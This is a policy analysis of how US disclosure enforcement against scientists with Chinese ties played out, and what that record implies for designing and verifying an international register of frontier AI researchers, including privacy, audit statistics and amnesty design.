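Jia and colleagues found that scientists with Chinese co-authors became somewhat more likely to move abroad after 2018 than those with other foreign co-authors. They call this evidence suggestive, and the share who moved was small. Li and colleagues found that 92% of scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing at the end of 2021, compared with 95% of the others. In a group of 6,926, that gap is about 200 people. It doesn't measure how many left the country, because some may have taken jobs in American companies,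 and a scientist who moved to Beijing and kept publishing would count as still publishing.

The clearest changes in movement are among students and recent graduates. Flynn and colleagues used online CVs to study 129,223 people who started doctorates in science and engineering between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, the chance that an ethnically Chinese student chose an American university fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students, or about 15% of the whole sample's average of 24%. They estimate that at least 5,760 Chinese students went elsewhere or did not enrol because of the tensions. Among new graduates of American universities, the chance of taking a first job in the United States fell by 3.6 points, or about 4%.

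Few doctoral applicants would have had a US grant on which to conceal anything, so nearly all of these people were innocent of the offences NIH was investigating. This does not show whether they were reacting to enforcement.

### Other possible causes

The pandemic could explain part of any change after 2019. Chinese border controls would have hurt an American who relied on a laboratory in Shanghai even if NIH had never written to a university. Jia and colleagues found that the fall in citations began in 2019, before the pandemic, and that leaving out papers about COVID made no difference. But NIH sent its letter in August 2018, which left little time to affect research published in 2019. Aghion and colleagues account better for Chinese restrictions because both groups of scientists they compared worked in China. Flynn and colleagues avoid the problem because their data end in 2019.

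Their results are harder to attribute to enforcement, however, because the changes began in 2016, about two years before NIH's letter and the China Initiative. Flynn and colleagues blame a broader sense of hostility. They point out that Chinese applications and enrolments fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states, and that the effects reached ethnically Chinese people from third countries and researchers with Chinese surnames but non-Chinese given names. This suggests that some scientists would have been put off even without investigations.

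Jia and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. They allowed Asian scientists' results to follow a separate trend, so a less welcoming climate for Asian scientists in general should not have produced their main finding. They also found larger falls in fields where NIH paid for more of the research. But the Justice Department and NIH acted in the same year, and none of the studies can separate their effects.

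Visa rules could plausibly have caused some of the fall in student numbers. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields. But Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found no rise in student visa refusals. The new visa rules are less likely to explain the losses of established professors, though they could have made it harder to bring in students and visitors.

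China's better pay and larger research budgets are a more plausible explanation for senior scientists' departures. They do not explain the student results very well, because the students who avoided America mostly went to other English-speaking countries and were no more likely than before to enrol in China. Among senior scientists who left, the share going to China rose, which could reflect better conditions there, fear in America or both.

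### Since the China Initiative ended

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey by Xie and colleagues, so it isn't clear whether fear eased after February 2022. *Pandora's Box*, a medical journal column, reports that in 2024 Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH's director, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers who might feel targeted. She promised to repair relationships, but some scientists thought her response did not go far enough.

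Chinese scientists were still leaving the US in 2026, but these recent departures are poor evidence about disclosure enforcement, because scientists of every background had new reasons to go by then. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counted more than a dozen very prominent Chinese departures that year, and attributed the wider trend to both hostile American policy and larger research budgets in China. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that nearly a fifth of physical scientists surveyed by the American Institute of Physics had lost federal funding since early 2025.

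The figures on AI researchers have similar problems. A study by the think tank Carnegie China found that the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4% in 2022 to 34.2% in 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reports that Damien Ma, who co-wrote the study, described both a push and a pull and called China's AI industry "formidable".

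Those shares could have changed without anyone leaving America. Suppose there were 1,000 top researchers in 2022, with 464 in the United States, 271 in China and 265 elsewhere. If the American number stayed the same while China's rose to 551 and the rest of the world's to 342, the shares would match those for 2025. China does train many of its own researchers. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports a Hoover Institution and Stanford study which found that China produces people who work on frontier models and have never studied, worked or published abroad. The study also found that China was winning back researchers who had spent years at American institutions.

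The United States still has far more Chinese AI researchers than China has foreign ones. The ratio was 30 to one in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Most of the Chinese researchers had not left, despite any fear they felt.

Company employees may also react differently from professors who depend on federal grants. A 2025 study by Sim and Hong, cited by Flynn and colleagues, found that tensions between the US and China led highly skilled Chinese immigrants in the American private sector to put more effort into their jobs.

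## How would an international declaration of AI researchers differ from the US system?

In the US system, scientists disclose their own ties to a funder, whereas a state filing an international declaration would disclose its experts to rival states. A US funder can cut off a grant or make a laboratory hand over a contract. Rival states could do neither, and the declaring state might itself have something to hide. The US record is therefore a fair guide to what happens when a listed researcher has an undeclared second job, but a poor guide to whether the list is complete.

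No such agreement exists, so the right-hand column describes what one would probably involve:

| | US disclosure rules | Personnel declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The scientist, through a university | A state or a laboratory |
| Who receives it | An agency of the scientist's own government | Other states, including rivals |
| What it contains | One person's posts, funding and other support | Many people's names, employers and roles |
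| What the receiver can do about an omission | Refuse or end grants, bar the scientist, call in prosecutors | Complain, impose sanctions, suspend its own side of the agreement |
| Who gains from an omission | Usually the scientist, sometimes a foreign sponsor | Possibly the state, the laboratory and the researcher together |

### Leverage

When NIH writes to a university about a scientist's undeclared foreign post, the university has reason to cooperate because it has other grants to protect. A government asked by a rival about one of its AI researchers would have much less to lose, and could answer selectively or refuse on grounds of national security. Unless the agreement allowed inspections or interviews, the rival could then respond only with measures out of proportion to one missing name, so states might well let small omissions pass.

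American scientists who hid foreign ties from NIH often had to hide them from their employers too. This helped NIH, because about half of its cases came from the scientist's institution or the FBI. If a state deliberately left people off its declaration, their laboratory would presumably be following instructions, and the state's police would not report the omission to a foreign government. That would leave only the method NIH staff used in the other 135 cases, which was to compare grant documents with published papers. Even for that method, NIH relied on universities to supply the contracts that showed what a post involved.

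A reciprocal agreement would have an advantage over the American system because both countries would file lists of their researchers. Fuzhou University never had to tell NIH or NSF whom it employed. Under an agreement, a researcher with jobs in both countries would appear on both lists, and anyone who compared them would notice. This would work best for second jobs that neither government knew about. A government that had arranged the second job and wanted it kept secret would leave the name off.

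### Missing ties and missing people

Suppose a country declares 2,000 people at four laboratories. It lists one of them, Dr Moreau, as a researcher at a private company. That entry is missing a tie, because it leaves out the two days a week that Moreau spends on a military AI project. The list is also missing people, because it includes none of the project's 400 full-time staff.

The American experience suggests that in cases like Moreau's, some entries would be incomplete because nobody asked the right question, just as many universities did not ask their scientists about every kind of foreign support. A company that had never asked its engineers about outside work would pass on the same gaps without anyone lying. Other people would hide a second job because declaring it would cost them money, and a few would deny it when asked.

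The US system is a much weaker guide to the 400, because NIH always knew from the start which scientists it was dealing with. A scientist cannot lead an NIH project without appearing on the application, so hardly anyone avoids the system and still gets the money. A laboratory that funds its own research gains nothing by putting an engineer on a list, and neither does the engineer. Perhaps the closest American parallel is the law requiring universities to report foreign gifts. Universities left out billions of dollars, but the Education Department at least knew which universities existed.

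Another state could compile its own list and estimate the number of missing people from the overlap, as ecologists do with fish. If the two lists are independent, the estimated total is the number declared, multiplied by the number found independently, divided by the number on both lists. With invented figures:

| | Careless state | State hiding a project |
|---|---|---|
| True number of researchers | 2,400 | 2,400 |
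| Declared | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Found independently by another state | 300 | 300 |
| Of those, also declared | 250 | 300 |
| Estimated total | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Estimated missing people | 400 | 0 |

The careless state forgot people at random, so the gaps show up in the comparison and the estimate is right. The other state declared everyone whom outsiders could easily find and left out 400 people with no public trace, so the comparison shows no gaps. The method can therefore measure careless omissions, but a state that knows how its rivals search can defeat it. To find the hidden project, the rivals would need another source, such as a defector or an intercepted message.

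### Would published papers work?

NIH's staff could use papers because academic scientists have good reasons to name their institutions and funders. Frontier AI companies are under less pressure to do so, and their practices vary widely.

Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models names more than 3,000 authors. The Chinese company DeepSeek named nearly 200 people in its January 2025 report on the R1 model and marked those who had since left. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which covers the models' abilities and safety tests, does not list individual authors. A rival could learn far more about DeepSeek's staff from its report than about Anthropic's from the system card.

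Where companies do name people, the names are more useful for finding people missing from a declaration than for finding undeclared ties. Unlike those in many academic papers, the long author lists in company reports generally credit everyone to the company and don't show who else employs or pays them, so they would not reveal Moreau's two days a week at the military project. But if 30 of the people in DeepSeek's report were absent from China's declaration, other states would have good reason to ask about them. Some might have moved to other work, so the marks beside departed staff would help.

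Matching authors to declared researchers would be harder than in NIH's cases, because the author lists often give no email address, department or persistent identifier. If a company employed two people called Wei Zhang and declared only one, an outsider could easily think the declaration was complete.

A bigger weakness is that companies can stop naming authors whenever they like. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months for competitive reasons. A company that can hold back a paper can also hold back the names, and a government could order it to. An academic who stopped publishing for five years to hide a post in Wuhan would probably damage their career, but an AI company may pay an engineer just as well for unpublished work.

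Papers would still be a good check on university researchers, including those who split their time between a university and a company. But a declaration would mainly need checking at the laboratories that train the most capable systems, where how well papers cover the researchers depends on each company's publishing habits.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, hid his ties to two Chinese companies from Google for about a year and a half. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. His employment agreement barred him from other work directly related to Google's business, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). In June 2022 a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. By May 2023 he had founded Zhisuan, a company in China, to develop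 software for training large AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he also copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account.

Google nearly found out on December 8, 2023, when an investigator questioned Ding on a video call after security staff noticed some later uploads. Ding said he had no other job, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, raising money for Zhisuan. He had given his badge to an intern in California, who swiped it so that he appeared to be at the office. Google's monitoring was supposed to raise an alert when an employee's laptop and badge were in different places, but it missed the discrepancy.

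Around December 29, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing five weeks earlier. MiraclePlus, the startup incubator that organised the event, had published a write-up the next day that named Ding and described his work at Google. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

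In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The trade secret convictions stood, and he received one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing.

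The jury convicted Ding of taking files, and prosecutors did not charge him with failing to declare his companies. But his case is a good test of what a personnel declaration could have revealed. The entry "Linwei Ding, Google, software engineer" would have been accurate. If the form had also asked about outside work, he would probably have given the same answer he gave Google's investigator.

A Chinese declaration might have helped if it had listed him as Zhisuan's chief executive, because his name would then have been on both countries' lists. Such a listing seems unlikely, because Zhisuan had only two full-time employees when it began pitching to investors. An agreement on frontier AI would probably exclude such a small company, since states would otherwise have to track thousands of startups.

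Google also had much better access to Ding than a foreign government would have. It held his contract, his badge records and the logs from his laptop, and it could question him. The search was still difficult because one of Google's systems recorded about 3 trillion data points a day. Ding had also copied text in a way that removed the labels Google's software looked for.

His need for publicity eventually exposed him. Founders have to impress investors and academics have to publish, so both leave a public record of their work. Searches of startup events and company registers might therefore find some ties at private laboratories that don't appear in papers. They would not find an engineer on a secret government project, who needs neither investors nor publications.

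### Lists that states already keep

States could build on existing practice, because some already track people who work on AI. By most accounts, China has gone furthest. In 2025, according to press reports, Chinese officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* explains that the officials feared travellers might leak technical information, or that a foreign government might detain executives as diplomatic leverage. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their foreign trips in advance.

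By May 2026, some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. Bloomberg's sources said officials were adding people to a list based on their importance to the country, rather than just their seniority or employer. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, noted that the exact criteria were still unclear.

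Border rules that took effect on September 15 also allow China to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Two weeks later, the Taiwanese news report *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relayed a new Bloomberg story that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children now needed approval even for short trips, and that officials planned to add more people over time. The measures were not a complete ban on travel.

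Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources for its reports on the travel list, and China's industry ministry did not answer its questions in May. If the reports are right, China has already identified at least some of the people it would have to declare. But the travel list depends on officials' private judgement of who matters, whereas a declaration needs a rule that outsiders can apply, such as "everyone who trains models above a certain size". The list also names the people China most wants to protect from foreign attention, so it would be least willing to declare them.

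The travel limits also make any declaration harder to check. Researchers who rarely go abroad meet fewer foreign colleagues at conferences, so outsiders would hear less about who works on what. Bloomberg suggested that the limits might also push ambitious engineers to leave China before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

Canada's system is more like the American one. Under its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, which took effect in May 2024, the federal research councils screen grant applications in certain sensitive fields, including AI. They refuse to fund a project meant to advance one of these fields if any researcher on it is currently affiliated with a listed institution or receives money or in-kind support from one. The government's list has about 100 institutions, mostly in China, with others in Iran and Russia. Researchers with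 named roles in an application must attest that they have no such ties.

The Canadian form is simpler than the American ones because researchers only have to confirm that they have no ties to any institution on a published list. This leaves less room for confusion about which affiliations count. But the government learns nothing from the form about a researcher's post at an unlisted institution, which could include a laboratory that opened after officials wrote the list. Researchers with a listed tie must also give it up or lose the grant, so they are tempted to hide it, as they are under the American bans.

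As far as outsiders can tell, neither China's system nor Canada's produces a full list of the country's AI workforce. China's reported list covers people officials consider important. Canada's attestations cover applicants for public grants, so an engineer at a Toronto company that takes no federal research money does not have to make one.

### What a rival could do with the list

A shared list would give foreign governments the names, employers and roles of people whose skills they badly want.

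Recruitment is the mildest use of a declaration. Ding's case shows how much effort it can take to match a foreign engineer with a job. He began talking to a Chinese recruiter in August 2020, and between 2021 and early 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little success. One company turned him down because he had too little experience developing graphics chips. A declaration that gave each person's exact role would have made such a search much faster. Engineers might benefit because they would get more job offers, but a laboratory would object to sending its competitors a directory of its staff.

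Foreign governments could also use the list to pressure researchers. A researcher with parents or children in another country may be vulnerable to threats against those relatives, and a complete list would help that country's officials decide whom to approach. Officials could also stop a named researcher at the border. China's reported fear that foreign governments might detain its executives suggests that it would take this risk seriously.

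In extreme cases, states have killed scientists. In March 2007 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1747 imposed sanctions on people connected with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, including the scientists Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Abbasi-Davani survived a bombing in Tehran in 2010 and died in Israel's attacks of June 2025. Their killers probably had much better information than a public sanctions list and may not have used the list to choose them. Still, a government that saw frontier AI as a military threat could have similar reasons to target the people who build it, and its rivals would know that when they decided which researchers to declare.

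How much a list would add to these dangers depends on what is already public. Google has published the names of more than 3,000 people who contributed to Gemini 2.5, and many engineers describe their jobs on networking sites. A rival would learn little from seeing those names again, but would learn more from exact roles and from the names of people at laboratories that do not publish them. But those details would also be the most useful for checking whether a declaration was complete.

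The danger to researchers would also give states a respectable reason to leave people out. An American scientist can rarely cite personal safety to justify omitting a foreign grant, but a government could plausibly withhold 50 names on those grounds. The other parties could not easily tell whether it was protecting the researchers or hiding their project.

### Data protection

In the European Union, a person's name, employer and role count as personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of this data to countries without comparable protection, but it allows them under a binding agreement between public authorities that includes suitable safeguards. China's Personal Information Protection Law also allows transfers under international treaties. Privacy law therefore probably wouldn't prevent a declaration if the negotiators wrote the necessary protections into the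 agreement.

Enforcing those protections would be much harder. A treaty could limit the list's use to verification, but once a foreign intelligence service had a copy, no European regulator could check how it used the names. Hackers would also want the list, and even a government that kept its promises might fail to protect it. In 2015 the US government revealed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

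Researchers would also have less control over their entries than American scientists, who certify their own forms and can correct them. If a laboratory or ministry filed the entry, the researcher might never see it. A clerk could mistakenly list someone who tests models for safety as a weapons developer, and the researcher might learn of the error only when another country refused them a visa.

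## What rules for declaring AI researchers does the record support?

The American record supports a short form with precise definitions, a limited period for correcting mistakes, random checks, and a hearing for anyone accused of an omission. It gives less guidance on how to deter people who hide a tie on purpose. The rules below are inferred from how US agencies, universities and prosecutors behaved, and nobody has tried them on a register of AI researchers. Most would improve the entries for people a state has already listed but do little to reveal people it has left out.

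### Declare a few facts, with examples

Prosecutors charged Gang Chen of MIT over positions that the Energy Department said he did not have to list. Chen warned, in remarks quoted by AIP, that the same theory could apply to thousands of professors who had not listed every routine activity abroad. The parties to an AI agreement could avoid such disputes by asking only for each person's name, employer, main role and start date, and any other organisation for which they do AI work.

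They would also have to define who belongs on the list. If it covered anyone who spends at least 20 days a year training, modifying or testing a model above an agreed size, published examples could settle the common cases. An engineer who keeps the training computers running would count, as would a professor who advises on training runs two days a month, but a lawyer who reviews the laboratory's contracts would not. Clearer rules seem to have helped in the United States, where university officials and others told GAO that the common forms and other federal guidance had made disclosure less burdensome and more transparent.

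A precise boundary shows a state exactly how to stay outside it. A laboratory could give 300 engineers 19 days of work each, or train several models just below the size limit. Vague wording would not prevent this, because a state could then argue about every name. With a clear rule, an inspector who saw 300 timesheets with 19 days on them would at least know what to ask about. The parties could also define the group by access and list everyone with a login to the training computers. Laboratories probably keep login records already, and these are harder to alter than a description of someone's duties.

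### Let the employer file and the researcher confirm

Most of the NIH-funded institutions in the inspector general's survey did not ask their scientists about every type of foreign tie that the rules covered, according to The Washington Times (2022). Employers are therefore unreliable as the only source for a register. But a laboratory can file the names of 2,000 engineers from its payroll more consistently than the engineers can file their own forms.

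A sensible compromise would have the laboratory file each entry and the researcher check it, correct it and answer one question about outside work. Dr Moreau, the imaginary company researcher who spends two days a week on a military project, would then have to declare the project or lie about it in writing.

That signature proves little if Moreau's government wants the project kept secret, because officials could tell Moreau what to sign and refusing might be dangerous. No form can fix this problem with state secrets. Confirmation would still catch wrong job titles, people who have left, and second jobs that the employer doesn't know about. If a government orders a researcher to sign a false entry, the agreement should hold the government responsible and not penalize the researcher.

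### Allow corrections without penalty for a set period

American scientists had little reason to think that coming forward about foreign ties would save their careers. According to Valdez and colleagues, more than half of those whose own institutions reported them lost or left their jobs. A register of AI researchers would give people a better reason to come forward if it had a period in which anyone could correct an entry without penalty.

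The United States has tried this with taxpayers who hid foreign bank accounts. Beginning in 2003, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) let them declare the accounts and pay back taxes, interest and some penalties, generally without risk of prosecution. GAO's *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013) gives the results to December 2012:

| Programme | Standard penalty on the highest account balance | Disclosures |
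|---|---|---|
| 2003 (three months) | None | 1,321 |
| 2009 (about seven months) | 20% | 15,000 |
| 2011 (seven months) | 25% | 18,000 |
| 2012 (no closing date) | 27.5% | 5,000 so far |

The 2003 terms were the most generous, yet about five times as many people a month came forward in 2009. By then the IRS had become much more likely to catch people with unreported accounts. In 2007 an employee of the Swiss bank UBS told the US government how the bank helped Americans hide income. The next year a court let the IRS demand client information from UBS, which eventually handed over details of about 4,450 accounts. Congress had also raised the penalties for unreported accounts in 2004. The two programmes differed in other ways, including publicity, but leniency seems to attract few people who don't expect to be caught.

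An AI register should therefore open its correction period just before the checkers gain a new way to find omissions, such as comparing two countries' lists for the first time. Six months would probably give a laboratory enough time to question its staff.

The IRS designed its later programmes for deliberate cheats, a mistake that a register could easily repeat. *An Analysis of Tax Settlement Programs as Amnesties*, by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS, reports that more than half of the 2003 applicants had already reported their foreign income and had only failed to file a separate form. From 2009 the IRS nevertheless charged nearly everyone the standard penalty. Among people with the smallest accounts, the median penalty in the 2009 programme was nearly six times the median unpaid tax. The Taxpayer Advocate believes this probably damaged trust in the IRS,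 which can make people less willing to comply.

*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) estimates that enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion. Most did so outside the disclosure programmes, without admitting that they had broken the rules before. This was a problem for the IRS, which wanted the back taxes. A register mainly needs its current entries to be right, so it could let people correct theirs without having to admit past violations.

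In a 2021 letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, senators opposed an amnesty for scientists and worried about the signal it would send to anyone thinking of hiding a foreign tie. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (2015) gives them some theoretical support. In its model, lower fines for people who confess make evasion more attractive, although they also raise tax revenue net of administrative costs. The IRS also kept making new offers, as critics of amnesties would expect.

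But the IRS raised the penalty each time, up to 50% of the highest account balance for some people from 2014, so people who held out for better terms got worse ones. A register could copy this by letting researchers make corrections without penalty for six months and imposing increasingly serious consequences after that. The IRS closed the last programme in September 2018, after more than 56,000 taxpayers had paid $11.1 billion. The IRS's *Offshore Voluntary Compliance Program to end Sept. 28* (2018) attributes the closure partly to advances in third-party reporting. An AI register would have no equivalent of the foreign banks that report on taxpayers, so its checkers would have to find omissions by other means.

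### Check suspicious entries twice

GAO found that NIH mostly waits for an allegation before checking a scientist's declarations. The staff of an AI register could check everyone's, but they would have to deal with many false alarms.

Suppose a computer compares the entries of 10,000 declared people with scientific papers, company registers and other countries' lists. All the inputs here are invented. Two percent of the people, or 200, have left out a tie. The check catches 90% of the omissions and wrongly flags 5% of the correct declarations:

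- 200 × 90% = 180 true alarms
- 9,800 × 5% = 490 false alarms

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are real. The check wrongly flags only 5% of correct declarations, but there are 49 times as many correct declarations as incorrect ones, so most alarms are false. The overall alarm rate is realistic, since US agencies flagged possible foreign risks at about the same rate in the small-business reviews that GAO examined.

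Now suppose that someone looks at each of the 670 alarms and asks the employer for an explanation and documents. This second check also recognises 90% of the real omissions and wrongly upholds 5% of the false alarms:

| | After the first check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
| People still under suspicion | 670 | About 187 |
| With a real omission | 180 | 162 |
| With a correct declaration | 490 | About 25 |
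| Share of alarms that are real | 27% | 87% |
| Omissions missed | 20 | 38 |

The second check clears about 465 innocent people, but it also clears 18 who did leave something out. That is worthwhile if the next step could lead to someone losing a job. But the calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the computer confused two engineers called Wei Zhang and the reviewer relied on the same database, the reviewer might well confuse them too. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms, just 40% of the remaining alarms would be real.

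Alarms also become less reliable as omissions become rarer. If only 0.5% of the 10,000 had left something out, 8% of the alarms would be real after the first check and 62% after both. A scheme that worked well could therefore accuse mostly innocent people, unless its staff adjusted the checks as the omission rate fell.

### Audit a random sample

To know the error rate, the checkers would also have to audit people chosen at random. Suppose they thoroughly investigate 500 of the 10,000 entries and find no omissions. If the true rate were 0.6%, the chance of that result would be about 5% (0.994 to the power of 500). The checkers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.6%, or 60 people in 10,000. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of finding no omissions would be about 1 in 24,000.

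This assumes that the auditors find every omission in the entries they investigate. If they find only half, the limit after 500 clean entries rises to about 1.2%. Auditors without access to contracts or permission to interview the researcher could easily miss half.

A random audit of listed people cannot find anyone left off the list. A state could omit 400 engineers at a secret laboratory and still pass an audit of 500 entries if those entries were accurate. Inspectors could find some omissions by drawing 500 names from a laboratory's payroll or access records and looking for them in the declaration. This would reveal undeclared people at a known laboratory, but not a laboratory that the state never mentioned.

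Random audits are meant to measure accuracy, which NIH still can't do after investigating hundreds of suspects. They are a poor way to catch people. In the example with 200 omissions, an audit of 500 would be expected to examine only ten of the omissions. Governments may object that random audits waste effort on people nobody suspects, but at two working days each, 500 audits would take 1,000 days, or roughly five people's work for a year. Governments may also object to foreign inspectors reading engineers' contracts without a specific reason. To address this, a trusted official from the researcher's own country could sit in on each interview and black out technical details in the contract.

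### Keep checkers apart from prosecutors and immigration officers

Most of the scientists who told Xie and colleagues that they would avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Some of that fear was reasonable because US agencies and law enforcement work together. GAO explains that NSPM-33 directs research agencies to cooperate with their inspectors general and law enforcement in investigations of possible disclosure violations. The Energy Department's research security office works closely with the department's Office of Intelligence to look for risks, and NASA includes counterintelligence staff when it assesses an allegation.

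People have a reason not to correct a declaration if they expect the correction to reach a prosecutor or affect a visa. The staff who check an AI register should therefore work in a separate office from prosecutors and visa officials, and should not pass names to them.

That separation would be hard to defend if a checker found evidence of spying and kept quiet. The FBI's tips also led NIH to dozens of serious violations, and a limited exception would keep most of the benefits of such cooperation. Police and intelligence agencies could send tips to the checkers at any time. The checkers could pass a case back only if they had written evidence of theft or a deliberate lie, not just an unexplained second affiliation, and a lawyer from outside the office agreed.

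Immigration needs a firmer rule, because officials often have wide discretion to refuse a visa and the applicant may never learn the reason. A false alarm in the register could keep an engineer out of a country for years. If the checkers never shared unconfirmed alarms, the 490 innocent people in the example would not face that risk.

### Give the individual notice and a hearing

American scientists usually depended on their universities to contest an allegation, even though the universities had other grants to protect. AI laboratories could have a similar conflict of interest, because replacing one engineer might cost a company less than a dispute with an international inspectorate.

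Anyone named in an allegation should receive it and the main evidence directly, and have a chance to answer before any penalty. Deadlines would prevent cases from lasting almost five years, as Jane Wu's did at Northwestern. An agreement could give a researcher 60 days to reply and the checkers six months to decide, after which the allegation would lapse unless new evidence appeared.

A warning can also help a guilty person. Someone in Linwei Ding's position, with a flight to Beijing already booked, could use a few days' notice to delete files. So the checkers could first ask the laboratory to preserve the person's emails and access logs, then tell the researcher, and decide on a penalty only after hearing the reply.

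Secret evidence is harder to deal with. A government may know about an engineer's second job only from an intercepted message that it refuses to reveal. The checkers could use the message as a lead, but they should not penalise anyone until they have evidence they can show. Some guilty people would go unpunished. That seems acceptable for an undeclared second job, and if the message reveals a hidden project, the dispute is between governments anyway.

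### Publish outcomes by nationality

The four US agencies without usable data on scientists' race told GAO that they lacked the staff and systems to collect it, faced legal obstacles, or worried about how researchers would react. NSF mentioned privacy. GAO added that a 2025 executive order may limit what agencies can do with such data.

The staff of an AI register should publish, for each nationality, how many people states declared, how many the checkers examined, how many they cleared and how many they penalised. The number examined is essential because violation rates among the accused can be equal even when one group is accused far more often. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 declared people are Chinese nationals, and the checks flag 300 of them (15%) but only 370 of the other 8,000 (4.6%). If random audits found similar omission rates in both groups, the checkers would have to explain why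 they flagged Chinese nationals so much more often.

One year's audit would be too small for a reliable comparison. A sample of 500 would include about 100 Chinese nationals, and at a 2% omission rate only about two of them would have left something out. The checkers would need to combine several years of audits.

NSF's worry about privacy is the best argument against this rule. Someone could use nationality data for profiling, and small numbers can identify people. If a laboratory employs two Iranians and the report shows that one Iranian there received a penalty, colleagues will guess who it was. Publishing only worldwide totals, and combining any nationality with fewer than 20 declared people into a larger group, would mostly prevent such identification. A separate statistics office could hold the nationality data so that the people choosing whom to examine never see it. The figures would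 also miss unfair treatment based on ancestry rather than nationality, such as that of American citizens born in China.

### Limit what anyone may do with the data

NSF's ban of July 2026 made certain foreign ties a reason to refuse funding, even if the scientist had lawfully declared them. When scientists filled in earlier forms, they had no guarantee that agencies would not later use the same kind of information to exclude them. An AI agreement should say from the start that the parties may use the register only to verify compliance, and not for recruitment, sanctions, visas or export controls.

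Nobody could enforce that promise once a foreign intelligence service had a copy of the names. Giving governments fewer names is better protection. An international secretariat could hold the full list and give each government only totals by laboratory and role. The secretariat could also look for people who appear on two countries' lists. A government that suspected an omission could ask whether specific people were on the list, up to a limit of perhaps 200 names a year. Without a limit, it could submit the name of every engineer on a networking site and reconstruct most of the register.

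The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has long experience with this kind of secrecy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare chemical plants, including commercial ones, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them. States can mark their information confidential. OPCW staff may see only what they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. The convention provides for a commission to settle disputes about breaches of confidentiality.

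These rules have not kept everything secret. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had tried to break into the OPCW's network from a car parked next to its headquarters. In February 2020 an OPCW inquiry concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over its investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, though the two men say they were raising legitimate concerns about the investigation. Neither incident is known to have exposed a company's declaration, which suggests an international body can protect commercial information fairly well for decades.

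People need more protection than chemical plants, because a foreign government can recruit or threaten them. The Chemical Weapons Convention frees the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company harmed by a leak could not expect compensation from it. Researchers should have a right to be told if their entry leaks, and a fund should pay for their protection or relocation.

Central storage would require rival governments to trust the secretariat's comparisons instead of making their own, and some would refuse. The secretariat could let them send their own analysts to search the full list inside its building, without bringing phones or making copies. An analyst could still memorise a few names, but not thousands.

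### Would people still hide ties without the threat of prison?

People disagree mainly about whether a scheme like this would deter those who conceal ties deliberately. Clearer questions and correction periods help people who made mistakes, but someone hiding a lucrative contract already understands what the form asks.

Supporters of criminal penalties can point to the IRS programmes. According to GAO, the US government publicised more than 40 prosecutions of UBS clients and bankers from 2009. The IRS could offer people safety from prosecution because they faced a real risk of it. If nobody can go to prison for an omission, the organisers of a register have less to offer people who come forward.

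Opponents can answer that prosecution was a small part of what happened to American scientists. For every conviction in NIH's cases, about 40 scientists lost or left their jobs. A scientist judging by those frequencies would fear the two threats equally only if a conviction seemed about 40 times as bad as losing a job. Many prosecutions also failed, and they did serious harm even to innocent defendants. AIP reports that Chen told the New York Times his research programme at MIT had disintegrated in the year after his arrest.

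That comparison somewhat understates the role of the law, because people notice a well-publicised trial more than a quiet resignation. Universities may also have dismissed scientists partly because they feared legal trouble, and might have dismissed fewer without that threat. The Justice Department moved towards civil penalties in 2022, but NIH's later figures can't show whether more scientists hid ties as a result, because NIH was also looking less hard for hidden ties.

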